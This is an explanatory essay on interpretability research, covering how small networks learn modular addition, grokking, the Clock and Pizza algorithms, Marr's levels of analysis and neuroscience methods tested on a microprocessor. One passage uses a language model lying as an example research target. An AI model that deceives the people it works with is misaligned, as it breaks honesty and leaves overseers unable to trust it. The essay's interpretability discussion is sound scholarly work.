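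An explanation is more convincing if someone uses it to predict the effect of a new design. Petrov and colleagues wrote in 2021 that people had long hoped to design better networks by understanding existing ones, but were unsure whether anyone had yet succeeded in a significant way. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* describes a modest success. It observes that even models with gated attention have a few channels with very large activations for nearly every token, and proposes that these activations act through the normalization step, where they scale down all the other channels. If so, a gate after that step should make them unnecessary. Adding one reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and slightly lowered the loss, from 1.957 to 1.951.

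## A small network that adds, explained in all three modes

On a twelve-hour clock, 8 + 9 is 5, because the count starts again after 12. This is addition modulo 12, and the same rule works with any whole number p in place of 12. A network that learns this task receives two numbers, a and b, from 0 to p − 1. It scores every possible answer c in the same range, and its answer is the one with the highest score. Researchers have explained such networks in all three modes, partly because the task is so small. With p = 113 there are only 12,769 pairs, so they can test a trained network on every one.

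### The late jump in accuracy

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that networks trained on tasks like this one often memorise the training examples early and learn to handle new ones only much later, and quite suddenly. This delayed improvement is known as grokking.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied addition modulo p, with p = 113, in a single-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 ordinary units. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the possible pairs, going through all of them 40,000 times. It soon answered these pairs correctly but did badly on the other 70 per cent. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent.

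The network represents each number by 128 learned weights, called its embedding, which rise and fall in regular waves as the number goes from 0 to 112. A wave of frequency k completes k cycles between 0 and p, and there are 56 possible frequencies when p is 113. Only six were noticeable in the embedding, and the later parts of the network relied on five of those (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The activations of the units were also periodic.

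This description is compact, and it is surprising because the task isn't defined in terms of waves. It gave the researchers a strong clue to the mechanism, but it doesn't explain how waves could help a network add.

### Adding by turning round a circle

Addition on a clock face is rotation. With p = 12, each number is 30 degrees further round than the last, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 9 is at 270. Their angles add up to 510 degrees, which is one full turn plus 150 degrees, the position of 5.

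The network holds each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it can't simply add the angles. According to Nanda and colleagues, it uses the trigonometric identities for a sum instead. With w = 2πk/p,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 8 and 9 with k = 1, the first line gives (−0.5)(0) − (−0.87)(−1) = −0.87 and the second gives (−0.87)(0) + (−0.5)(−1) = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 150 degrees. The network then scores each answer c by how close it lies to this angle:

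cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The right answer, 5, scores 1, but its neighbours 4 and 6 score 0.87, so a little noise could reverse the order. The network therefore adds up scores from several frequencies. With k = 5, each step from one number to the next turns 150 degrees instead of 30, which sends the neighbours of 5 far away:

| Answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
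| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 or 6 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 or 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 9 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 11 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now has 2 and no rival has more than 1.

In the trained network, a weighted sum of five such cosines, one for each key frequency, accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the scores. Ablations supported this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing any of the other 51 did not raise it. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the rest had been slightly harmful noise.

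The researchers also tested the ten directions in the units' activations that carry the cosine and sine for each key frequency. Removing these directions raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. Keeping only these directions halved the original loss. The network therefore needs these directions, and they are enough on their own.

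### What the jump concealed

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they could look for it earlier in training. They recalculated the loss on the training pairs with the five key frequencies removed from the output. For the first 1,400 passes this loss fell along with the ordinary one, so the network was memorising without using those frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, the ordinary loss hardly changed on either the training or the unseen pairs, but the loss without the key frequencies rose, which means the network was coming to depend on them. Accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped only after that, while weight decay was removing what remained of the memorised solution.

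The accuracy curve had made a gradual change look sudden. Weight decay seems to drive much of the change, since the networks did not grok without it or a similar penalty. With enough training pairs, the delay disappeared, and the networks improved on training pairs and new pairs at the same time.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, measured the hidden progress differently. They trained simpler networks with p = 31 and found that accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90 per cent while the training loss varied by less than 8 per cent. They also fitted a separate output layer to the hidden activations, using only the training pairs. This layer reached 90 per cent accuracy more than 3,000 training steps before the network's own output layer did, so the hidden activations contained useful features well before the network could make full use of them.

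*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) goes further and concludes that grokking only sharpens an algorithm the network already has. Its evidence comes from networks that scored 0.40 per cent, while idealised copies built from the positions of the waves in their weights scored 95.8 per cent. But the researchers gave the copies clean waves where the originals had noisy ones, so they supplied part of the algorithm themselves.

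### Why waves give a larger margin

The mechanism doesn't explain why training produces waves, since other weights can also solve the task, including some that aren't concentrated at any frequency. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) offered an explanation based on the margin, which is the score of the right answer minus the highest score among the wrong answers. A network's overall margin is its smallest margin on any pair.

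In the example with 8 and 9, the margin is 1 − 0.87 = 0.13 with one frequency and 2 − 1 = 1 with two. This comparison is unfair because making all the weights larger increases any network's margin. If each of the two frequencies contributes half as much, the right answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 0.5. The margin is then 0.5, still almost four times as large as with one frequency.

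Training with weight decay pushes towards a large margin for a given size of weights, because the loss is lower for confident right answers and the decay penalises large weights. An earlier theorem shows that as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the best possible solution approaches the largest margin that weights of a fixed size can achieve. Morwani and colleagues worked out the largest-margin solution for modular addition. In that solution, each unit's weights for a, for b and for the answers c all follow waves of the same frequency, and every possible frequency appears in at least one unit.

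The proof first asks which single unit contributes most to the margin, averaged over all pairs and all wrong answers. This contribution is proportional to

Σⱼ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j)

where û(j), v̂(j) and ŵ(−j) measure how strongly frequency j is present in each of the three sets of weights. The sum runs over all frequencies except zero, and the total of the squared strengths is limited. Suppose a unit can afford one frequency at strength 1 in each set, which gives a sum of 1. If it divides the same budget equally between two frequencies, each has strength 0.71, and the sum is 2 × 0.71³, or about 0.7. Dividing the budget always costs something, so the best unit uses one frequency.

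The network as a whole needs many frequencies because its margin depends on the highest-scoring wrong answer. With p = 13 and all six frequencies at equal strength, the right answer scores 6 and each of the twelve wrong answers scores exactly −0.5. Because the wrong answers are tied, lowering the score of just one would not widen the margin.

The theorem assumes that p is prime and that the network has one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) units without offsets, each of which squares its input instead of setting negative values to zero. It also assumes that the training data include every pair, so it cannot explain why a network gets unseen pairs right.

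The penalty on the weights is also unusual, because it adds up the cubes of the units' sizes, where ordinary weight decay adds up squares. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls it non-standard, but it suits the way squaring units scale. Doubling all the weights of a squaring unit multiplies its output by eight, so eight small units get the same cubic penalty as one unit twice their size with the same total output. Doubling the weights of an ordinary unit multiplies its output by four, so ordinary weight decay doesn't favour large or small units either. The proof doesn't cover ordinary units, though, and they fit its prediction only approximately. When Morwani and colleagues trained them with ordinary decay, the strongest frequency typically had about 90 per cent of a unit's power, compared with almost all of it in squaring units with the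 cubic penalty.

### Few frequencies or all of them

The theorem predicts 56 frequencies for p = 113, but Nanda's network used five. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that the number of frequencies depends on the architecture. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding used all the frequencies, as predicted. Adding a learned embedding or more layers reduced the number to a handful, which grew only with the logarithm of p.

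They also proved that a few frequencies are enough. By their formula, four frequencies chosen at random for p = 113 give at least an even chance that the correct answer's score will exceed every other answer's by more than a tenth of the correct answer's score. This explains how a network can work with so few frequencies, but not why a learned embedding leads to fewer when more would give a larger margin. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why.

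A theorem about the best solution also doesn't explain how training reaches it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) makes this point about the whole line of work, noting that gradient descent need not find waves just because waves can solve the task. He et al. explained part of how it does. In networks that start with small random weights, every unit contains a little of each frequency, and the frequencies grow at different rates. The one that starts out strong, with its input and output waves already nearly aligned, grows fastest and eventually dominates the unit. Each unit therefore ends up with a single frequency, which depends on its random starting weights.

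### The Clock and the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that changing a network's architecture could lead it to learn a different algorithm. Zhong and colleagues called Nanda's algorithm the Clock. It has to multiply cosines and sines, which attention can do because it multiplies values by weights that depend on the input. They trained a second network whose attention weights were fixed and equal, so its attention could only add the two embeddings.

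This network uses the Pizza algorithm, which works with the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on a circle. On a twelve-hour clock, 8 and 9 add up to 5, and so do 2 and 3. The midpoint of 8 and 9 lies in the direction of 255 degrees, and that of 2 and 3 lies in the opposite direction, at 75 degrees. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre. Doubling the two angles gives 510 and 150 degrees, which are both the position of 5.

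The midpoint is close to the centre when the two numbers are far apart, so the scores have an extra factor:

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

For 8 and 9 the factor is 0.97. For 1 and 7, which are on opposite sides of the clock, it is 0, so the network gives this pair the same scores as 2 and 8, although the correct answers are 8 and 10. It needs other frequencies to separate them. With p = 59, the second network was 32.8 per cent accurate using one circle, 91.4 per cent using three, and 100 per cent using all six. On single circles, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained 75 per cent.

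Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention continuously between fixed and fully learned. Networks with weak attention mostly used the Pizza algorithm and those with strong attention mostly used the Clock, with a sharp change in between. Wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched, perhaps because their ordinary units could do more of the computation. Explaining the choice of algorithm by the architecture is interpretive, and the researchers tested this explanation by changing the architecture. But only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that learned the task had circular embeddings.

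Neither group explained how ordinary units, which add inputs and set negative sums to zero, could multiply waves or double an angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked this out for Pizza networks. Each unit responds most to midpoints in one direction, and its effect on the scores is a wave shifted by twice that angle. The directions are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the units approximates an integral:

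∫ max(0, cos(θ/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(θ − wc)

Here θ is w(a + b), φ sets a unit's direction, and the integral covers a full turn. Each unit acts like one of the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. Using this account, Yip and colleagues could prove limits on the error of these units without running the network on every pair of inputs.

He and colleagues found evidence that the exact shape of a unit's response matters little. After training a network, they replaced the function that sets negative sums to zero. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with the absolute value or the square, but fell to about 4 per cent with the cube. The cube changes sign when its input does, and such responses cancel when the units are spread evenly around the circle.

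### One algorithm or several

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but by the theorem only one number, 10, does both. Frequencies narrow down the answer in a similar but less exact way. In the table for 8 + 9, k = 1 favours 4, 5 and 6, while k = 5 favours 0, 5 and 10, so 5 is the only answer that does well on both.

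Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, made the stronger claim that the Clock doesn't arise naturally in practice. They trained hundreds of networks and also downloaded the two that Zhong and colleagues had used as examples. In both downloaded networks, the inputs to the ordinary units formed the filled disc of midpoints expected of a Pizza, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99 per cent of the variance.

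This is good evidence that the two networks begin in the same way, but their final scores differ. Zhong and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how little the score of the right answer depends on the distance between a and b. They found 0.85 for the Clock network and 0.17 for the Pizza. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports values above 0.97 on the same measure for every network, whichever learning rule trained it. Networks can therefore share an early stage and still produce different patterns of scores, so whether they use "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail "algorithm" includes. McCracken's abstract algorithm predicts that each frequency will rule out some answers, but it does not predict the Pizza's trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, so predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires the more detailed account.

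### Addition in language models

Periodic features also appear outside these small networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found them in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied ordinary addition in three mid-sized language models. The models represent numbers on a helix, a curve that circles while moving steadily in one direction. They appear to add two numbers by combining their helices with a method like the Clock. Interventions on the models supported this account.

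The mechanism therefore carries over in part to language models, but the margin theorem does not, because it depends on a complete table of sums in which every number plays the same role. A language model learns from text, where some numbers are far more common than others and sums are a tiny part of what it has to predict. Researchers would need a separate argument for why training on text leads to a helix.

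Nanda and colleagues doubted that their own method would extend easily to larger models. It took a lot of manual work, and their measures of hidden progress apply only to this task. They also had advantages that are rare elsewhere. One circuit produced nearly all of the network's behaviour, they could use established mathematics to guess the algorithm, and they could test that guess on every possible input. Someone who wants to explain how a language model summarises a report has no list of all reports and no formula for a good summary. Even with these advantages, it took nearly two years for anyone to explain what the ordinary units were doing.

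## How the three modes fit together and compare with Marr's levels

Researchers usually classify explanations of artificial networks with a different scheme, borrowed from neuroscience. It consists of the three levels of analysis that the vision scientist David Marr set out in his book *Vision* (1982). The computational level covers what a system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn inputs into outputs. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

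Marr illustrated his levels with a cash register, an example that He et al. (2024) reused to introduce the levels to interpretability researchers. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it might represent numbers in decimal, binary or Roman numerals, and each needs its own procedure. To add 27 and 15 in decimal, the register adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1 to get 42. A binary register adds 11011 and 1111 to get 101010, which is also 42. At the implementational level, either procedure could run on gears or transistors.

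Marr also explained why the register should add. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the items should not matter, paying for them in separate piles should not change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* gives the mathematical names of these requirements: the rule of zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses. Together they lead to addition. A register that multiplied prices would not meet these requirements, because one free item would reduce the whole bill to zero.

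### Where levels and modes come apart

Levenstein and colleagues describe Marr's computational level as a normative statement of a goal. That suggests a simple match, with the computational level as the interpretive mode and the two lower levels as the mechanistic one. The match fails when we try to apply each mode at each level of a mechanical register:

| | Descriptive | Mechanistic | Interpretive |
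|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | The register gives the sum of the prices | None, because this level leaves out the parts | Fair billing requires addition |
| Algorithmic | It stores prices as decimal digits | Adding column by column and carrying produces the sum | Decimal digits need no conversion for the display |
| Implementational | Each digit has a wheel with ten positions | A wheel that passes 9 pushes the next wheel one step | Ten positions are just enough for a decimal digit |

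Descriptions and reasons can occur at any level, and the computational level contains both. Marr defined it as "what the device does and why", but Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) say that most commentators have discussed only the "what". Shagrir (2010), in *Marr on computational-level theories*, argues that the "why" adds to the explanation by showing that the computed function suits the task. For example, an edge filter computes the difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels, which suits the task of finding objects because brightness often changes suddenly at an object's boundary.

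Later writers label Marr's levels in incompatible ways. Brette, in *What is computational neuroscience?*, matches the computational level with "what" and the algorithmic level with "how". Huth labels the computational level "why", the algorithmic level "what" and the implementational level "how". A researcher who claims to work at the computational level may therefore be describing a system's behaviour or giving a reason for it.

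Marr's reasons also draw on a narrower range of facts than interpretive explanations do. Bechtel and Shagrir trace Marr's reasons to the physical environment, and Brette reads Marr as treating the levels as independent, so that the lower ones do not influence the goal. Interpretive explanations often depend on limits inside the system. For example, the round early filters in Jack Lindsey's experiment depended on the width of one layer, so explaining them requires a fact about how the network is built as well as a goal.

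### Linking one level to another

Levenstein and colleagues propose that the three modes work together by connecting levels. They use "level" more loosely than Marr, for any degree of abstraction, and note that neuroscientists have never agreed on a list of levels. They say a description defines a level by which details it keeps and which it leaves out. A list of spike times, for example, leaves out the currents that produced the spikes. A mechanistic explanation connects a description to a less abstract one, as when the Hodgkin–Huxley equations are used to derive spikes from currents. The connection runs in one direction, since the currents are the mechanism of the spikes in this explanation and not the reverse.

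A normative explanation connects a description to a more abstract goal. For example, the hypothalamus, a region of the brain, helps keep body temperature steady. A neuroscientist can describe it as a thermostat or as a circuit of neurons with a negative feedback loop, and the goal of a steady temperature explains why the circuit has the loop. The loop can then be the goal that explains the developmental processes that connect the neurons.

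The chain from edges to objects in InceptionV1 fits the mechanistic half of this proposal well. Edge filters explain how a line detector responds, and the line detector in turn helps explain a curve detector. Interpreting the weights between the line and curve detectors required descriptions of both. Wheel and window detectors explain the car detector in the same way, though that account does not trace them back to curves.

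However, the steps in this chain are not levels of abstraction. Currents make up a spike, whereas an edge filter is not part of a curve detector but an earlier unit that sends signals towards it. The proposal still works if the phenomenon being explained is the network's ability to detect curves, because the edge filters and curve detectors are both parts of the circuit that has this ability. The lower level then consists of all the circuit's units and weights, whichever layer they are in.

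The interpretive half fits the early filters but is mostly missing for curve detectors. In the narrow-layer experiment, the goal (labelling photographs) is more abstract than the filters and the constraint (few channels) is less abstract, as Levenstein and colleagues would expect. Curve detectors may exist because so many objects have curved outlines, but the researchers who analysed the curve circuit did not test this by retraining the network on other images or another task. Interpretive explanations are also harder to build step by step. A mechanistic explanation of curve detectors can start from line detectors, which already have one, but the training objective applies only to the network's final output, many layers later.

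### Marr's levels in research on artificial networks

Some researchers first applied Marr's levels to training rather than to trained networks. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) discusses Jessica Hamrick and Shakir Mohamed's example of a network that learns from rewards. In that example, the computational level was choosing the actions that earn the most reward, the algorithmic level was the training algorithm, and the implementational level was a set of software choices, including the architecture. Davies and Khakzar object that this account leaves out what the trained network represents and which algorithm it has learned.

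They divide the study of trained networks into two kinds. In semantic interpretation, researchers look for the properties that a network represents and uses. In algorithmic interpretation, they look for the operations it performs on those representations. A common semantic tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a property, such as each word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A powerful probe can mislead researchers by learning the task itself. An extreme example is a language model that learns to write captions from the activations of a fixed image network, since its captions don't show that the image network can write.

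Identifying the properties a network represents and identifying the operations it performs both belong to Marr's algorithmic level, but they correspond to different modes of explanation. A list of represented properties is a description, while the operations can form part of a mechanism. Neither explains why training produced those representations or operations.

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, want researchers to work at all of Marr's levels and use the findings at each to narrow the options at the others. They complain that many studies stop after locating a component that affects a behaviour. For example, researchers had located layers in a GPT model that seemed to store facts, but this did not mean that changing those layers was an effective way to edit the facts. Vilas and colleagues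 suspect that the researchers had misjudged what the layers do because nobody had worked out the steps by which the model recalls a fact. Similarly, neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits were involved in speech, but they understood the parts better once they had proposed a sequence of computational steps.

Vilas and colleagues also doubt that anyone can study a network "without a priori theories", as some interpretability researchers hope to. Someone who examines units one by one has assumed that units are the right parts to examine, and superposition has since made that assumption doubtful.

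One practical reason to keep algorithms separate from implementations is that networks can implement the same algorithm differently. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed much the same across training and model sizes while different components carried it out. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, developed a way to estimate whether two models share an algorithm without first identifying it. They count two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent.

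### Whether researchers neglect the computational level

He and colleagues use deception as an example to show what each level would contribute. At the implementational level, researchers would look for the parts of a model that are involved when it lies. At the algorithmic level, they would work out how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and how it combines them. At the computational level, they would have to define lying for a model and identify its purpose and the inputs that cause it. He and colleagues judged that most research had focused on implementation, with some work on algorithms, and that the computational level remained "relatively underexplored".

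How fair this charge is depends partly on which meaning of "computational" is used. He and colleagues use the term to include careful studies of behaviour, such as an experiment in which researchers showed image networks a picture of a cat with elephant skin. The networks relied more on texture than on shape, and later work suggested that this preference came from the training data rather than the architecture. AI researchers test behaviour all the time, though He and colleagues think they rely too much on accuracy scores from hand-picked tests. He and colleagues also acknowledge work on general principles, including scaling laws, but complain that such work is rarely connected with research on the mechanisms of particular behaviours.

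Later studies have weakened the charge. Wurgaft and colleagues derived the rise and fall of in-context learning from loss and complexity, and several groups have tested what purpose attention sinks serve. But proposed frameworks for the field still tend to omit the question of why training favoured a mechanism. Hu and colleagues, for example, offer five principles for inferring mechanisms, none of which covers this question. They recommend checking whether researchers have chosen the right parts, whether the network uses the information in them, what each part does, how the parts depend on one another, and what stays the same across networks. He and colleagues gave no count of papers, so it is hard to say how much the balance has changed since 2024.

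Mechanistic explanation is still far from complete, despite the greater attention it receives. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) finds that current methods typically explain only a narrow subset of a model's capabilities, prompts or neurons. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a growing collection of results, with little agreement on a framework to unify them.

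### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much researchers can learn from data and interventions without a theory of what the parts are for. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, as if it were a brain. Engineers understand this chip completely, so anyone can check any finding about it. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and their connections accurately enough to simulate it running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, which Jonas and Kording treated as the chip's behaviours.

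Jonas and Kording first imitated brain lesions. They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one, while disabling any of the rest had no effect on whether the pictures appeared. Transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that any program might use. If only one of the three games needs a certain operation before its first picture, the transistors for that operation will look specific to that game, even though a fourth game might need them too. A neuroscientist might therefore wrongly conclude that some of the 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors".

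Tuning curves were just as misleading. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched on as a spike, and plotted its spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the five they present have no direct role in setting it. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game. Average activity in patches of the chip also had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were only by-products of the computation.

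Other methods found real features of the chip. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some followed the chip's clock and one followed its switching between reading and writing memory. Another method, which tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another, found some true connections and missed others. But together these findings did not provide the explanation that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next.

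The descriptions were accurate and the lesions had real effects, but without a hypothesis about function they did not reveal a mechanism. Someone who knows that a processor needs an adder can search for a group of transistors that turns two digits into a sum and a carry, then predict which errors will occur if one of them fails. Jonas and Kording suggest better theories, experiments that isolate a single operation, and methods that search for hierarchical structure. Nanda and colleagues had such a theory for modular addition and used it to decide which directions to ablate.

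In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026) interprets the chip study through Marr's levels and concludes that interpretability researchers are repeating the mistake with probes and activation patching. This conclusion is too sweeping, because patching can test a specific hypothesis about an algorithm, as the swap from Texas to California did.

### Replies to the chip study

One objection is that the chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. A reader on Slashdot, a technology news site, quoted the machine-learning specialist Gaël Varoquaux as saying that the two could hardly be more different. Jonas and Kording had discussed many of the differences but thought most of them should make the chip easier to analyse, since it has one type of transistor, no randomness and few modules. Yet a simpler system can still suit these methods less well. For example, more than two fifths of the chip's transistors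 were essential to every game, whereas a large brain can usually lose a single neuron without noticeable effect.

Artificial networks are a fairer test in this respect, and *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using them as one. Tuning curves have worked better on these networks than on the chip. In InceptionV1, researchers used them to identify curve detectors and later confirmed the finding by examining the weights.

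*From Action to Cognition* defends lesion studies, arguing that they have contributed mainly by separating the components of an ability, not by finding specialised brain areas. If one patient can recognise faces but not read, and another can read but not recognise faces, the two abilities must depend on partly different processes, wherever these are located. By this reasoning, the mistake with the chip would be naming a transistor after a game. Comparing failures across many simpler tasks might have made it possible to group the transistors by operation.

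Brains and artificial networks can compensate for damage, a difficulty that the chip study also left out. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on a brain region in zebra finches. Temporarily silencing the region disrupts the birds' song immediately, but the birds recover after permanent damage to it. The immediate effect came from disturbing downstream regions. In language models, later components can likewise make up for some of the loss when researchers ablate an attention head.

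### What it takes to understand a network

People who train a network know even more about it than Jonas and Kording knew about their chip. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) notes that they have every connection, the behaviour of every unit, the learning rule and all the training examples, and discusses what more they would need to understand the network.

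Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. In 2019, Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording (a co-author of the chip study) argued that such networks are much easier to understand through the code than through the tuning and connections that result from it. They conjectured that the same is true of brains. The objective, learning rule and architecture may therefore provide a compact explanation, even if nobody can briefly describe the weights.

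This is close to Abbott's view that what matters about a network is how people constructed and trained it. The same few lines of code can explain features in many networks, including ones that nobody has examined. But the code is short partly because it leaves out the training images, which determine much of what the network learns. It also cannot explain differences between networks that share it, such as the frequency a particular unit uses in a network that learns modular addition. And an engineer could know every line of CLIP's code without realising that a paper label could make the model misclassify an apple.

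In *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, Ierusalem and Senin (2019) replied to Lillicrap and Kording with a tougher standard. If someone says that the best network for a task has 100 layers, a person who understands networks should be able to answer that 101 would be better. Few engineers could do this from the code alone, but they could pass the test by trying both networks, which would not require much understanding.

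Olah and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2020, proposing that single neurons and even single weights are worth serious study, for thousands of hours if necessary. A circuit can explain an error like CLIP's, but a full account of every weight could be as long as the network itself. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) sensibly requires that a successful explanation compress the system, so storing a complete simulation of it does not count.

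The neuroscientist Samuel Gershman doubts that circuits will be enough. In The Transmitter's *Trading places*, he argues that neuroscience and machine learning are exchanging their traditional aims. Neuroscientists increasingly judge models by how well they predict recordings, for example on the public leaderboard Brain-Score, while machine-learning researchers have begun looking for causal mechanisms. The two fields also share methods. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, the linear probe is essentially the same as a technique neuroscientists already used to read information from brain scans.

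Gershman argues that prediction cannot replace explanation. The Parkinson's drug L-DOPA relieves symptoms by raising dopamine levels, and can also cause headaches. An algorithm might use a patient's headaches to predict symptom relief, but treating the headaches with a painkiller should not affect that relief. To find the mechanism, researchers have to manipulate the parts of a system and see which predictions still hold.

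Machine-learning researchers who do this run into problems that neuroscientists already face. Finding circuits is computationally difficult. Gershman also points out that researchers can change a behaviour by editing weights outside the part they had identified as its source, so a successful edit does not confirm that they found the right place. A simplified picture of a network's activity can also fit the training data well but fail on new data.

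These are good reasons not to rely on a single method, but they do not show that the search for circuits is hopeless, since it has succeeded in some networks. Gershman's contrast between prediction and causal mechanism also leaves out the interpretive mode, where machine-learning researchers have the advantage of knowing the training objective.

That advantage is smaller than it seems, because a large model has many abilities that its objective does not specify. He and colleagues compare next-word prediction to reproduction in evolution. Reproduction may be evolution's only objective, but biologists still need more specific functions to explain how an animal finds food or chooses a mate. Similarly, researchers who want to explain a language model's arithmetic need a more specific goal than predicting text, and they have to find evidence for that goal themselves.
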